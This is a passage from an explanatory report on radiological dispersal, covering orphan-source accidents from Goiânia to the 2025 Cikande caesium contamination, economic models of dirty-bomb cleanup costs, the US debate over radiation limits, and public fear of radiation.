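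Lage, Freitas-Junior and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of ionizing radiation as a risk factor for the incidence*, mapped 1,286 breast cancers from the central districts against radiation measurements taken from a car. They found no association, and the few clusters of cases were far from the contaminated sites. The districts that contain those sites had more than twice the breast cancer rate of the rest of the city, but their residents are also older and richer and have easier access to doctors. Both studies are reassuring about the city today, but neither could have detected harm to the few hundred people with substantial doses, because their cases would be too few to notice among thousands of others.

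In the newest study, *Somatic copy number variations as long-term genomic biomarkers of ionizing radiation exposure*, Pereira (2026) compared 20 exposed people with 25 others, looking for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. The exposed group had about a third more of these changes, and the number rose with dose. The changes are a lasting record of exposure, not an illness, and a study of 45 people cannot show whether they lead to one. Evidence about the next generation is mixed. Curado and colleagues cite research that found more mutations in children with an exposed parent, while Rahal and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in mutation rates between exposed and unexposed people.

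Psychological problems are the most common health problems among the exposed people on the state's register, followed by high blood pressure and diabetes (Mariano, Nunes and colleagues, *Perfil sociodemográfico e situação de saúde dos pacientes expostos ao césio 137*, 2023). The last two are common in any ageing population. The psychological illness is easier to connect with the accident, given the bereavement, months in hospital, demolished homes and years of rejection. But a register without a comparison group cannot show how much of this illness the accident caused.

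### How far the comparison with an attack goes

The accident supports the view that scattered radioactive material causes much more disruption than death in a city. People slept in the same house as the caesium, put it on their skin and swallowed it, and four died. The authorities screened a ninth of the population, hundreds of workers spent months on the cleanup, and farmers far from the city lost sales.

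Some differences between Goiânia and a bombing, though, suggest that a bomb would kill fewer people, while others suggest it would kill more. The long delay made the accident worse. If anyone had recognised the radiation on 18 September, when the dealer bought the scrap, the child would not have eaten with caesium on her hands and the two employees would not have spent days next to the source. CNEN put this first in its list of lessons. An explosion would bring emergency crews with detectors, probably within minutes or hours, and few people would take glowing debris home from a bomb site. This difference alone should mean that the same amount of contamination would kill fewer people after a bombing than it did in Goiânia. A release that nobody noticed would be more like the accident.

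How people received their doses also limits the comparison. All four who died had handled the source or lived with it, and the child had swallowed a large amount. Measurements confirmed that inhalation was not a major route of exposure. After an explosion, many people might inhale the material as the plume passed, so the accident provides no test of that part of the planners' calculations. It is also not evidence against Acton, Rogers and Zimmerman's argument about exceptional attacks.

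A dirty bomb attack would probably cause more disruption than the accident did. The worst contamination in Goiânia was at scrapyards and small houses in one of the poorer parts of the city, which crews could demolish and remove more easily than an office tower or a railway station. An attack would also leave people wondering whether there would be another. The IAEA warned that officials are usually tempted to set strict limits like those in Goiânia after an accident that spreads contamination, and a government that had just been attacked would probably feel at least as much pressure to do so.

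None of the people who spread the caesium knew what it was, so contaminating a neighbourhood takes no technical knowledge once someone has a strong, soluble source. The accident does not show that a deliberate attack would be easy, because the men who took the source were sick within days and had no guards to get past. Its owners had left it in a ruined building.

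## Other accidents with lost radioactive sources

An orphan source is a radioactive source that someone has lost, abandoned or stolen and that no regulator controls. Goiânia's is the most famous, but others have turned up in scrapyards, a forest and steel furnaces. The results have varied widely, depending largely on whether the source stayed in one piece. An intact source can kill the few people who spend time close to it. If a source goes into a furnace, the material spreads much more widely, mostly at doses too low to make anyone ill, but the cleanup can be very expensive.

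### Intact sources in Thailand and Georgia

In 1999 a company in Bangkok moved several disused radiotherapy machines, which it had no licence to keep, to an unguarded site. Scrap collectors got hold of part of one in late January 2000. The part contained cobalt-60 and carried a radiation symbol and a written warning. According to the IAEA, the collectors did not recognise the symbol or understand the language. On 1 February they took the part to a scrapyard in neighbouring Samut Prakan province, where a worker dismantled it and the source fell out without anyone noticing.

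The source lay in the yard for more than two weeks, until doctors treating sick scrap workers suspected radiation and alerted the authorities. Ten people had received high doses, up to about 6 grays. Three people who worked at the yard died within two months.

About 1,900 people lived within 100 metres, but distance protected most of them. Even without shielding, someone 50 metres from a small source receives 1/2,500 of the dose at one metre. The capsule had not leaked, so the area needed no decontamination after a team recovered it. A court later ordered the Thai regulator to pay the victims about 5 million baht, then worth around $120,000.

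In December 2001 three men from Lia, a village in western Georgia, were gathering firewood in the mountains when they found two metal objects so warm that the snow had melted around them. The objects contained strontium-90. Soviet engineers had used the heat from its decay to generate electricity for remote radio equipment. The men kept the objects close to their backs overnight for warmth and began vomiting within hours.

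About three weeks passed before hospital doctors recognised radiation sickness. The men had received whole-body doses of very roughly 1 to 5 grays, and far more to the skin of their backs. One died in 2004 after nearly two and a half years of treatment. Recovery crews reached the sources in February 2002 and worked in short relays to limit their doses. The harm in both accidents was closer to that from a hidden source than from a dirty bomb, because no radioactive material spread.

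### Sources melted in Mexico and Spain

In December 1983, a hospital worker in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, sold parts of an unused radiotherapy machine as scrap. The machine contained thousands of tiny pellets of cobalt-60. The pellets were solid metal, so they did not dissolve or cling to people as the caesium salt did in Goiânia, and relatively little cobalt contaminated the city. But some pellets went to foundries with the scrap, and cobalt stays in the steel when the scrap melts.

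The foundries turned the scrap into table legs and about 6,600 tonnes of reinforcing bars. Nobody knew the metal was radioactive until 16 January 1984, some six weeks after the sale, when a lorry carrying some of the bars took a wrong turn near Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, and set off a radiation alarm. By then builders had put some of the steel into new houses. Inspectors visited more than 17,000 buildings, and the authorities had 814 of them partly or wholly demolished. A few people received doses of several grays, mostly at the scrapyard or near the contaminated pickup truck. None of them died of acute radiation syndrome, probably because they were exposed over weeks instead of hours.

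When a caesium source is melted with scrap steel, the caesium leaves the furnace with the fumes and dust instead of staying in the steel. This happened on 30 May 1998 at the Acerinox steelworks near Algeciras, in southern Spain. The plant had radiation detectors for incoming scrap, but they missed a caesium-137 source. Filters caught most of the caesium, and lorries took the contaminated dust to other plants before anyone realised. The rest went up the chimney. Monitoring stations in France, Italy and other countries measured caesium in the air at up to about a thousand times the usual level, still far too little to endanger anyone. The Spanish regulator heard about the accident roughly ten days after it happened. Six workers were slightly contaminated, and nobody became ill. The accident cost about $26 million, mostly in lost production.

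In these cases, detection failed or did not exist. Taiwan, where contaminated steel also ended up in people's homes, has required steelmakers with furnaces to install radiation detectors since 1995. By 2018 Taiwan had recorded more than 1,000 cases of radioactive material in scrap metal, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Radiation Safety Control of Steel Mills Equipped With Smelting Furnaces*.

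### How investigators traced the caesium at Cikande

In early August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found caesium-137 in a sample of frozen shrimp from Indonesia. The exporter, PT Bahari Makmur Sejati (BMS), had its factory on the Modern Cikande industrial estate, west of Jakarta. The sample contained about 68 becquerels per kilogram, less than 6% of the level at which the FDA's guidelines call for action. The ICRP's factor for caesium that an adult swallows is 0.013 microsieverts per becquerel, so the dose from eating 10 kilograms of that shrimp would be:

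10 kg × 68 becquerels per kg × 0.013 microsieverts per becquerel ≈ 9 microsieverts

That is about one day of average natural background radiation. The shrimp mattered mainly as a sign that something had gone wrong near the factory.

Investigators found traces of caesium in the factory's blower and ventilator, which suggested it had come in with the air. They widened the search to two kilometres and found higher readings at a pile of scrap and at a steel smelter, PT Peter Metal Technology (PMT), according to Tempo's *Did Indonesia's Shrimp Radioactive Contamination Come from a Neighboring Factory?* Readings at the smelter were at first three to five times the normal level. In late August inspectors measured radiation at the furnaces. The highest reading was 700 microsieverts an hour, according to *Penanganan Perkara di Bidang Perlindungan dan Pengelolaan Lingkungan Hidup* (2025), from the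 Indonesian food ministry, Kemenko Pangan. Anyone standing there would have exceeded the US yearly limit for the public in about an hour and a half.

PMT had operated only from September 2024 to July 2025, melting scrap into stainless steel for export to China. Caesium in the scrap vaporised in the furnace and drifted across the estate. Caesium also left the plant in rocky material, which people spread on the ground to prevent mud, as one resident, Marwan, recalled in Asia News Network's *Irradiated neighbourhood*.

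Finding the source of the caesium took longer. By December 2025 police had questioned 40 witnesses and provisionally concluded that it came from discarded industrial equipment within Indonesia that its owners had not stored or disposed of properly, according to Kemenko Pangan. Antara News' *Indonesia probes foreign source of Cesium-137 contamination* reported that the environment minister had at first suspected a foreign source, arguing that only reactors produce caesium-137 and Indonesia has none. This argument was weak because Indonesia has research reactors and its factories already use equipment that contains caesium.

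Investigators had not identified the equipment or its owner. PMT had bought about 3,450 tonnes of scrap, from 66 suppliers in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Indonesia's database of radioactive sources covers only material from 2010 onwards, according to slides published by JAEA (2025), Japan's atomic energy agency, so an older source might not be in it. Police named the smelter's director as a suspect under environmental law and said they were still investigating others.

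### Relocation and cleanup

The contamination reached 22 factories on the estate. In October 2025 the government temporarily moved 91 people out of nearby homes while crews removed caesium from the area, according to VNA's *Indonesia accelerates Cesium-137 radiation decontamination* (2025). By the end of the month, crews had decontaminated all 22 factories and taken away 558.8 tonnes of contaminated material, the national police (Polri) reported in *Govt Completes Cesium-137 Decontamination of 22 Factories in Cikande* (2025). Decontamination continued in residential areas and landfills.

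The government chose the closed smelter to store the waste temporarily. By December it held more than 1,130 tonnes of contaminated scrap, and police arrested four people for allegedly stealing 200 kilograms of it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Four arrested for allegedly stealing radioactive scrap metal in Cikande* (2025). Selling it would have put contaminated metal back into the scrap trade.

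The health ministry confirmed that nine people had been exposed to caesium (Indonesia Sentinel, 2025). No one is known to have died. The IAEA's *EMERCON Advisory* (2025) cited the Indonesian regulator's assurance that the public had not been contaminated. The later relocation suggests that this assurance was premature or narrowly worded, but does not strictly contradict it, because the soil around a house can be contaminated even if the people living there are not.

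Many more people lost their jobs than had measurable caesium in their bodies. PMT and BMS both stopped operating, and hundreds of workers received no severance pay, according to Mongabay's *Radioactive leak in Banten exposes workers to danger reveals regulatory failures* (2025). A couple who had both worked on the estate also described uneven medical care. The husband was taking nine tablets a day, while the wife's former employer had arranged only a brief examination and some vitamins.

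### Trade restrictions and the position in late 2026

BMS shipped about 12 million pounds (5,400 tonnes) of shrimp to US ports in July and August 2025, according to *Radioactive Contamination Suspected in Recalled Frozen Shrimp*, a news report on Drugs.com. The FDA blocked the company's products, and stores including Walmart and Kroger recalled shrimp they had already sold. The FDA said that no food that tested positive had reached the US market. It said the recalls were justified because the company appeared to have prepared or stored the food in unsanitary conditions, and because long-term exposure to low doses might be harmful.

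The FDA then found 732 becquerels per kilogram in cloves from a different company, in Surabaya, at the other end of Java. This was still below its action level, and the smelter does not obviously explain it. From 31 October 2025 the agency used a legal power for the first time, requiring every shipment of shrimp or spices from Java and from Lampung, a province of Sumatra, to be certified free of caesium. The rule covered thousands of producers who had no connection with Cikande. The March version of FDA's *Import Alert 99-52* (2026) also kept BMS and the clove exporter on a stricter list, which they could leave only after an accredited auditor had checked their controls.

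Other countries followed the American lead. Saudi Arabia suspended imports from four Indonesian shrimp companies and lifted the suspension on 24 May 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia's shrimp exports to Saudi return to normal after ban lifted* (2026). Xinhua's *Indonesia launches 1st radioactivity testing lab to boost seafood exports* (2026) reports that in June Indonesia opened its first laboratory for testing seafood for radioactivity.

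Certification kept the American market open to Indonesian shrimp after the accident. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Indonesian officials certified 6,291 containers of shrimp, worth about $933 million, according to Antara News' *Indonesia guarantees safety of US-bound shrimp, spices* (2026). The government says US regulators did not turn back any certified shipments. Every container now needed a certificate because of the contamination, although no food the FDA tested had exceeded its action level.

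On 19 October 2026, more than 14 months after the FDA's first finding, Indonesia declared the emergency phase over. It kept the certification system, which the official in charge of explaining it called the new standard for exports to the United States. Ahnaf reported in *Kontaminasi Cesium-137 di Cikande Terkendali, Pengawasan Tetap Berlanjut* (2026) that radiation detectors would also stay in use at Cikande and checks on factory emissions would continue.

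### Few deaths, widely spread costs

| Accident | Radiation doses | Deaths | Time before authorities knew | Area affected and main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samut Prakan, 2000 | Ten people with high doses, up to roughly 6 grays | 3 | 17 days | One scrapyard; medical care and compensation |
| Lia, 2001 | Roughly 1 to 5 grays, more to the skin | 1 | About 3 weeks | A forest site; long hospital treatment and recovery of the sources |
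| Ciudad Juárez, 1983 | Several grays to a few people, over weeks | None from acute radiation syndrome | About 6 weeks | Steel sold in two countries; 814 buildings partly or wholly demolished |
| Acerinox, 1998 | Very low | 0 | About 10 days | Several industrial plants, with traces across Europe; about $26 million |
| Cikande, 2025 | Nine people with confirmed exposure | None known | Unknown, at most 11 months | 22 factories and nearby homes; lost jobs and export controls on two regions |

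All four people who died had handled an intact source or worked beside one. Material from the three melted sources travelled much farther but is not known to have killed anyone through acute radiation syndrome, as would be expected once it was diluted. Goiânia was worse because people both spread the caesium and lived close to it.

The costs depended less on dose than on where the material went and how strictly officials responded. Acerinox lost millions of dollars while its furnace stood idle, and Indonesian shrimp farmers needed certificates even if their ponds were hundreds of kilometres from the smelter. No common accounting exists for the five accidents, so ranking them by cost would be a mistake. No one can rule out later cancers from these accidents either.

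### What accidents cannot show about an attack

These sources ended up where they did through chance and the scrap trade, whereas an attacker would choose the place and would probably prefer a crowded one. Doses from the melted sources were also low partly because of the steelworks. At Acerinox, filters caught most of the caesium before it reached the open air, and a dirty bomb would have no such filters. The accidents are therefore good evidence that widespread contamination need not kill many people, but weak evidence for an upper limit on deaths from a dirty bomb.

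The accidents in the table are also a biased sample, because investigators write detailed accounts of accidents that injured someone or set off an alarm, and a source that rusts unnoticed in a shed leaves no record. The average lost source probably does much less harm than these did.

Finally, the accidents show that owners and regulators sometimes lose control of dangerous sources, occasionally for months, but not how likely an attack is. The people who picked these sources up, like those in Goiânia, were not looking for radioactive material. An attacker would have to seek out a suitable source and use it before anyone noticed the loss.

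## What contamination, cleanup and closed areas cost

Many people who lost money because of the caesium at Goiânia and Cikande never went near it. Economists who estimate the cost of a dirty bomb try to count such losses as well as the cleanup. Their totals range from a few hundred million dollars to several trillion, mostly because they make different assumptions about the cleanup standard, how long the area would be closed and how long people would avoid it afterwards.

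### Where the money goes

Emergency response is the first cost and usually one of the smaller ones. It covers police and fire crews, medical care, radiation surveys and temporary housing. In a preliminary 2005 study of the costs of nuclear and radiological attacks, a US national laboratory allowed $2,600 to $4,500 for each person who had to leave home. At those rates, moving 10,000 people would cost at most $45 million.

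Decontamination costs much more. Crews wash or scrape streets, roofs and walls, dig up soil and clean the insides of buildings. If cleaning a building would cost more than the building is worth, they may demolish it, and the owner then has to replace it. The laboratory assumed demolition wherever contamination had to be reduced by more than a factor of ten. Cleaning and demolition both produce waste. Disposal is worth counting separately because its price depends heavily on where the waste goes. A licensed site for radioactive waste charges far more than an ordinary landfill.

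While this work goes on, owners cannot use their buildings and the businesses inside cannot operate. Their suppliers and customers lose money too. Some of this lost business is only delayed, and some goes to competitors. People can avoid the area long after it reopens. Customers may shop elsewhere, workers may want higher pay to come back, and investors may want a higher return. Eraker's *Cleanup After a Radiological Attack* (2004) identifies how quickly commercial areas return to use as a large influence on the long-term cost.

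Some of these losses are easy to count twice. The price of an office building reflects the rent buyers expect from it, so adding the fall in its price to the lost rent counts part of the same loss again. A city's losses can also be larger than the country's, because firms that leave one city often reopen in another.

Businesses would probably have little insurance against a dirty bomb. Insurers generally exclude radiological attacks from property cover or limit what they pay, according to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. GAO considers this a financial risk for the federal government, which people might expect to pay instead.

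### Why the cleanup standard matters so much

A cleanup standard is the yearly dose that the remaining contamination may give people once the work is finished. Contamination thins out with distance, so a stricter standard brings in more ground. A simple rule is that the area above a given dose varies inversely with that dose:

area above the standard = k ÷ standard

Here k depends on the release and the weather. If half a square kilometre is above 20 mSv a year, then by this rule 10 square kilometres are above 1 mSv a year. Tightening the standard from 20 mSv to 1 mSv a year therefore multiplies the area by 20. Real plumes are less regular, especially among buildings, but the rule is a fair approximation. When the national laboratory calculated the fallout from a nuclear explosion in open country, 238 square kilometres exceeded 20 mSv a year and 4,249 exceeded 1 mSv, about 18 times the area.

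A stricter standard adds ground that is mostly only lightly contaminated, but it also makes the worst ground harder to clean, so the bill does not necessarily rise more slowly than the area. A street at 40 mSv a year needs its dose halved to meet a standard of 20, and cut by a factor of 40 to meet a standard of 1. Under the inverse rule, half of the area above any standard needs its dose cut by a factor of two or less, and a tenth needs a cut by a factor of more than ten. The table combines these shares with the laboratory's cleanup costs for an ordinary American urban area of about 1,300 people per square kilometre.

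| Reduction in dose needed | Share of the area above the standard | Cleanup cost per square kilometre (2005 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 2 | 50% | $130 million |
| A factor of 2 to 10 | 40% | $182 million |
| More than a factor of 10 | 10% | $275 million |
| Average | | $165 million |

The average cleanup cost per square kilometre is the same whatever the radiation standard, so the total cost rises in proportion to the area. Cleaning half a square kilometre to 20 mSv a year would cost about $83 million, and cleaning 10 square kilometres to 1 mSv a year would cost $1.65 billion.

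Costs could be far higher in dense city centres. The laboratory used $24 billion per square kilometre for the densest areas, nearly 90 times its figure for heavily contaminated ground in an ordinary urban area. It extrapolated the $24 billion from the $1.5 billion New York spent clearing and restoring the 16-acre World Trade Center site, which it acknowledged was not typical even of New York.

The United States had no cleanup standard for a radiological attack in 2005, so the laboratory tested five existing limits and guidelines. The strictest, which the EPA applied to old polluted sites, was 0.15 mSv a year, a twentieth of the average natural background dose. The loosest was 50 mSv a year, the limit for radiation workers. In January 2006 the Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines that let officials choose much looser standards after an attack than the law required at polluted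 industrial sites, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Issues Cleanup Guidelines for Dirty Bomb Attack* reported. Critics said people who returned would face a high risk of cancer.

### Three models and their assumptions

The same laboratory produced the largest estimate, roughly $5 trillion for one large device in a very densely built city cleaned to the strictest standard. That was half its figure for the country's yearly output. Nearly all of it was for cleaning and replacing buildings, and almost none came from deaths. The cost rose steeply for standards stricter than 5 mSv a year. The laboratory had concentrated on nuclear weapons and regarded its work on dirty bombs as unfinished.

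Rosoff and von Winterfeldt (2007) showed how heavily the trillion-dollar figure depends on its assumptions. They found that the cleanup cost could fall by a factor of 1,000 when they replaced the standard of 0.15 mSv a year with 1 mSv and the price of licensed disposal with one closer to that of a landfill. Under the inverse rule, the looser standard explains a factor of only about seven. The remaining factor of about 150 suggests that the price of disposal matters even more than the standard. But the saving depends on someone agreeing to take the waste, and in Goiânia residents and politicians fought over where it should go.

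They mainly wanted to know how the cost of interrupted business grows with time. They could not predict how long a large commercial site would stay shut, because that would depend on how officials and workers reacted, so they tested three closure lengths. They put each into an input-output model, which traces how a loss in one industry reduces sales in others.

| Length of closure | Estimated loss | Loss per day |
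|---|---|---|
| 15 days | $300 million | $20 million |
| 120 days | $63 billion | $525 million |
| One year | $252 billion | $690 million |

During a short closure, most customers would wait or find supplies elsewhere, and little would be lost permanently. After some months, firms across the country would run out of parts or goods to sell, and some would close. The upper figures are probably too high, because an input-output model allows for little adaptation by firms. In their conclusion, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt give a lower range for the same closures, roughly $130 million to $100 billion.

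They expected people to be fairly resilient in other ways, assuming that property prices in the contaminated area would fall by 25% and business activity by 10%, and that both would recover after a year. On those assumptions, evacuation, lower property values and stigma would cost billions of dollars, but not tens of billions.

Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about stigma. They started from a US government planning scenario in which explosions kill 180 people and contaminate about 36 city blocks. They then modelled the effects of closing a district of similar size, which produced about 2% of its county's output, for 30 days. They used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how wages, prices and investment adjust after a shock.

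The district's businesses lose $1.4 billion of output in this scenario, and the county's economy shrinks by $1.9 billion in the first year. Deaths and injuries account for only $27 million of lost output, because the model includes the work people would have done but not the value of their lives. Avoidance costs $35 million in the first year, since workers and capital cannot move away quickly, but $3 billion in the fifth. If the annual cost then falls to zero by the tenth year, avoidance costs about $15 billion in total, eight times the other losses.

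Nearly all of that $15 billion depends on the assumption that investors would demand higher returns for years. Giesecke and colleagues based the size of the effect on studies of property near hazardous waste or disease outbreaks, where prices fell by 0 to 36%, and chose 15%. If property prices and investors' confidence recovered within a year, as Rosoff and von Winterfeldt assumed, most of the long-term loss would disappear. The model also covers only one county, so a firm that moves to the next county counts as a loss. It leaves out the cleanup bill, which would raise the total.

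A later version, published in 2012, replaced some of these assumptions with a survey of 625 people, who saw mock news reports about an attack. On average they wanted 25% more pay to return to work in the district, whereas the earlier version had assumed 0.25%. They were also more reluctant to visit than people who read about an earthquake that killed 195, according to Decision Research, the institute where two of the team worked. CREATE, a US research centre on the economics of terrorism, reported a total of nearly $16 billion over a decade, with avoidance costing 15 times as much as the immediate damage. Both versions give about the same total, but their inputs differ so much that this is weak confirmation. People may also behave differently after a real attack than they expect to when answering a survey.

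More recent government estimates are similar. Sandia National Laboratories, which models dirty bombs for the US government, estimated losses of $24 billion to $30 billion in studies from 2017 and 2018, according to GAO. Most of the estimated losses came from economic and social disruption.

The lowest and highest of these estimates differ by a factor of more than 15,000, partly because they describe different releases in different places and count different things. Errors also multiply. If the contaminated area and the cleanup cost per square kilometre are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the cleanup bill is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the unknown length of the closure adds further uncertainty to the total. Tens of billions of dollars is a reasonable planning figure for a serious attack on a city centre. The cost would reach trillions only if a government required cleanup to far below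 natural background radiation across a large, dense area and paid full price for waste disposal.

### What one building in Seattle cost

An accident in Seattle provides an actual cost to compare with the modelled estimates. On 2 May 2019 a contractor was removing an irradiator containing caesium-137 from a research building at the University of Washington. The contractor was working for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that helps hospitals and universities get rid of such machines. The crew accidentally broke open the caesium capsule, and a small amount escaped. Ventilation systems and lift shafts carried it through the building, and some reached the roof of the building next door.

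The accident exposed thirteen people. Ten of them went to the emergency room and left the next day, according to Associated Press' *Radioactive substance spills at UW Medicine building* (2019). Three weeks after the accident, the university told staff that they might have to stay away for at least another six weeks. It kept the whole building closed for nearly two years, until April 2021, although *Dose Modeling for Harborview Research and Training Facility* describes most of it as minimally affected. The serious contamination was in the loading dock and one corner of the floors above.

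The closure disrupted more than 80 research programmes, and over 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to relocate. Several researchers could not find another laboratory to take them and looked for jobs elsewhere.

During the cleanup, the NNSA estimated that the work could cost up to $60 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 33*. The agency later estimated the cost of the whole accident at $156 million. The later figure is higher partly because it includes reconstruction and other costs.

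The national laboratory estimated in 2005 that cleaning a square kilometre of ordinary city would cost between $130 million and $275 million. Inflation since then explains only a small part of the difference. Those rates therefore seem much too low for places where caesium gets inside large buildings. Fifty buildings like the one in Seattle would cost nearly $8 billion, not counting business lost outside them.

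The Seattle incident may have been unusually expensive, however. The caesium escaped indoors, where ventilation spread it, and a research building full of equipment and laboratory animals is harder to clean than a street or a block of flats. After an outdoor attack, much of the material would stay outside. On the other hand, the university did not have to win back frightened customers, and cleanup crews were not competing with dozens of other sites for workers and disposal space.

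### The American dispute over radiation limits

These costs could change if the US government changes the dose it considers acceptable, which it has been debating since 2025. In an order that May, the president said that the linear model and the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The aim was to make nuclear power cheaper and quicker to build.

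In November 2025 experts thought the NRC might raise the public dose limit fivefold, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Trump's new radiation exposure limits could be 'catastrophic' for women and girls*. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, criticised the NRC's planned changes in the same magazine on 27 May 2026. CounterPunch's *Radiation Exposure Rule Changes to Increase Cancer Rates* (2026) cited von Hippel's article as a detailed analysis of the changes' "dire consequences" and predicted that the NRC would abandon the linear model.

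The NRC's July proposal was milder, since it kept the linear model and the main dose limits. It would replace ALARA with precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. It would also raise the dose limits for material that facilities release into air and water, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). For example, Scientific American reports that nuclear power plant operators currently aim to keep the dose from waste water to 0.03 mSv a year or less, but under the new rule they would have to act only if it reached 0.25 mSv.

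The NRC argues that ALARA often added costs "without a measurable safety benefit" (Plumer, 2026, *U.S. to Overhaul Radiation Safety Rules to Spur Nuclear Expansion*). Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the principle was a "moving target" for regulation. In the same article, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that some people's permitted doses could rise even though the overall cap stays the same. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott (2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). The NRC's rule was still a proposal in late August (Michigan Public, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*).

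Changing the NRC's limits would have little direct effect on the response to a dirty bomb, because they apply to organisations that hold licences for radioactive material. It would not alter the EPA's relocation guidelines or set a cleanup standard after an attack. But officials who had to choose a standard in a hurry would probably look to existing limits, and without ALARA they would have less reason to keep cleaning once a district had met the limit. The NRC's limit for the land under a closed nuclear site is 0.25 mSv a year. If officials stopped at 1 mSv instead, the inverse rule implies that they would have a quarter of the area to clean. If the NRC had raised the public limit to 5 mSv and officials had adopted it, the area would have been a fifth of what it is at 1 mSv.

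Some rough arithmetic shows what the extra cleaning buys. Suppose 10,000 people live on ground that gives them 2 mSv a year, and crews halve the dose. Under the linear model, this avoids:

10,000 people × 0.001 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 0.5 deaths in the first year

If 10,000 people started at 2 mSv a year, halving their dose would avoid about 11 deaths over 30 years, allowing for the decay of caesium-137. At the density in the laboratory's costing, they would occupy about 7.4 square kilometres, which would cost nearly $1 billion to clean, or about $90 million for each death avoided. US agencies usually value preventing a death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. If the same people started at 20 mSv a year, halving their dose would avoid about 110 deaths at the same total cost, or $9 million each. By this measure, cleaning is worth the money at around 20 mSv a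 year and poor value at 2 mSv. The calculation ignores non-fatal cancers and the value of living without worry, which would make cleaning better value. It also ignores the shielding people get indoors, which would make cleaning worse value, and assumes that the linear model holds at low doses.

A looser standard could still be expensive if people did not trust it. They might stay away from a district that officials had declared safe at 20 mSv a year, and the lost business would cancel out the savings on cleaning. Giesecke and colleagues assumed that half of the long-term avoidance came from fear of leftover contamination, and put the resulting loss at about $6 billion in present value. Another month of closure for more cleaning would cost $1.9 billion in lost business, plus the cleaning itself, so it would pay for itself only if it reduced that fear-driven loss by at least 31%. They left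 open whether more cleaning would reassure people that much.

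## Public fear of radiation and the disruption it causes

Much of the long-term cost in these estimates comes from people avoiding a district, sometimes after it has become safe enough to use. Fear also affects whether people shelter, drive away or go to a hospital in the first hours. Most of the evidence suggests that people would stay fairly calm and look for information, rather than panic as planners have often assumed. But large numbers of cautious people can still empty a district or overwhelm a clinic.

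People began calling dirty bombs "weapons of mass disruption", a play on "weapons of mass destruction", after Michael Levi and Henry Kelly of the Federation of American Scientists used the phrase as the title of a Scientific American article in November 2002. The article opens with an imagined explosion that seriously hurts nobody. Alarm spreads when the radiation detectors on a fire engine go off. Levi and Kelly expected such an attack to cause panic, more cancer and expensive cleanups.

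American law classifies radiological weapons as weapons of mass destruction. In *The Dirty Bomb Distraction*, the physicist Richard Muller called this a mistake that could lead to overreaction. He suggested that the deaths from a dirty bomb might come from car accidents as people fled. Levi, Kelly and Muller all assumed that many people would react badly.

### Why people fear radiation more than its measured risk

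In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, both put nuclear power first, while experts in risk assessment put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but students ranked them 17th and League members 22nd. The students' and League members' concern about radiation therefore depended on its source, as they worried more than the experts about nuclear power and less about X-rays.

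Slovic found that two groups of characteristics explained most of the differences between hazards. He called one "dread". People dread a hazard if they cannot control it, if it could kill many people at once, and if those at risk did not choose it or do not benefit from it. The other was unfamiliarity. A hazard seems unfamiliar if people cannot see it, its effects take years to appear, or scientists seem unsure about it. Nuclear hazards scored very high on both.

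A dirty bomb would have nearly all of these characteristics. The attack would be deliberate, the contamination may be invisible, any cancers would come decades later, and experts openly disagree about how harmful low doses are.

Some of this fear is reasonable. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year, while other people also considered who imposed the risk and how severe the harm could become. Someone can accept the official estimate of deaths and still object more to a radiation dose from a terrorist attack than to the same dose from a hospital. Slovic also argued that an accident can cause great social harm without killing anyone, because people treat it as a sign of what might happen next.

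### Whether people would panic

Panic means fear so strong that people no longer act sensibly and may, for example, trample others to escape. People who are afraid and take precautions are not panicking.

In November 2006, Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died of polonium poisoning in London, and investigators found radioactive contamination at several places in the city. For *Public information needs after the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko* (2007), Rubin, Page and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adult Londoners by telephone and interviewed 86 people who had been in a contaminated restaurant or hotel bar. Only 11.7% of those surveyed thought their own health was at risk, according to King's College London's *Litvinenko poisoning caused limited public concern* (2007). Several compared the affair to a James Bond film, and 80% thought the health authorities' response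 was about right.

The poisoning had one obvious target, though, so most people could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to do with them. People who thought it was terrorism had 2.7 times the odds of feeling at risk, and those who thought the public was the target had 5.9 times the odds, according to a summary by NEJM. If 10% of people who thought the public was not the target felt at risk, for example, an odds ratio of 5.9 would mean that about 40% of those who thought it was the target did. The calm of 2006 is encouraging, but a city would probably react less calmly to a dirty bomb in a shopping street, which would clearly be aimed at the public.

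After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, officials advised pregnant women and children to leave, but 54% of the local population went, according to Gauntlett, Amlôt and Rubin's review of 31 studies, *How to inform the public about protective actions* (2019). Asked why, 68% of those who left mentioned the official advice, 46% fear of harm and 41% confusion. Parents were more likely to go. Far more people left than officials had advised, but families who left together because their children had been told to go were not panicking.

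In most of the studies that Gauntlett and colleagues reviewed, people's choices depended on what they believed about the danger and where their families were. But panic was a common reaction in Greece after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, while in parts of West Germany people mostly distrusted what officials told them.

Avoiding a contaminated district can be reasonable for each person but expensive for the city. A shopper with two similar supermarkets nearby loses almost nothing by choosing the one outside the district, even if shopping inside it would add only a tiny risk. If thousands of shoppers do the same, the supermarket inside the district closes. Telling people to be rational would do little to change this, because they already have a sensible reason to shop elsewhere.

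### Demand for screening

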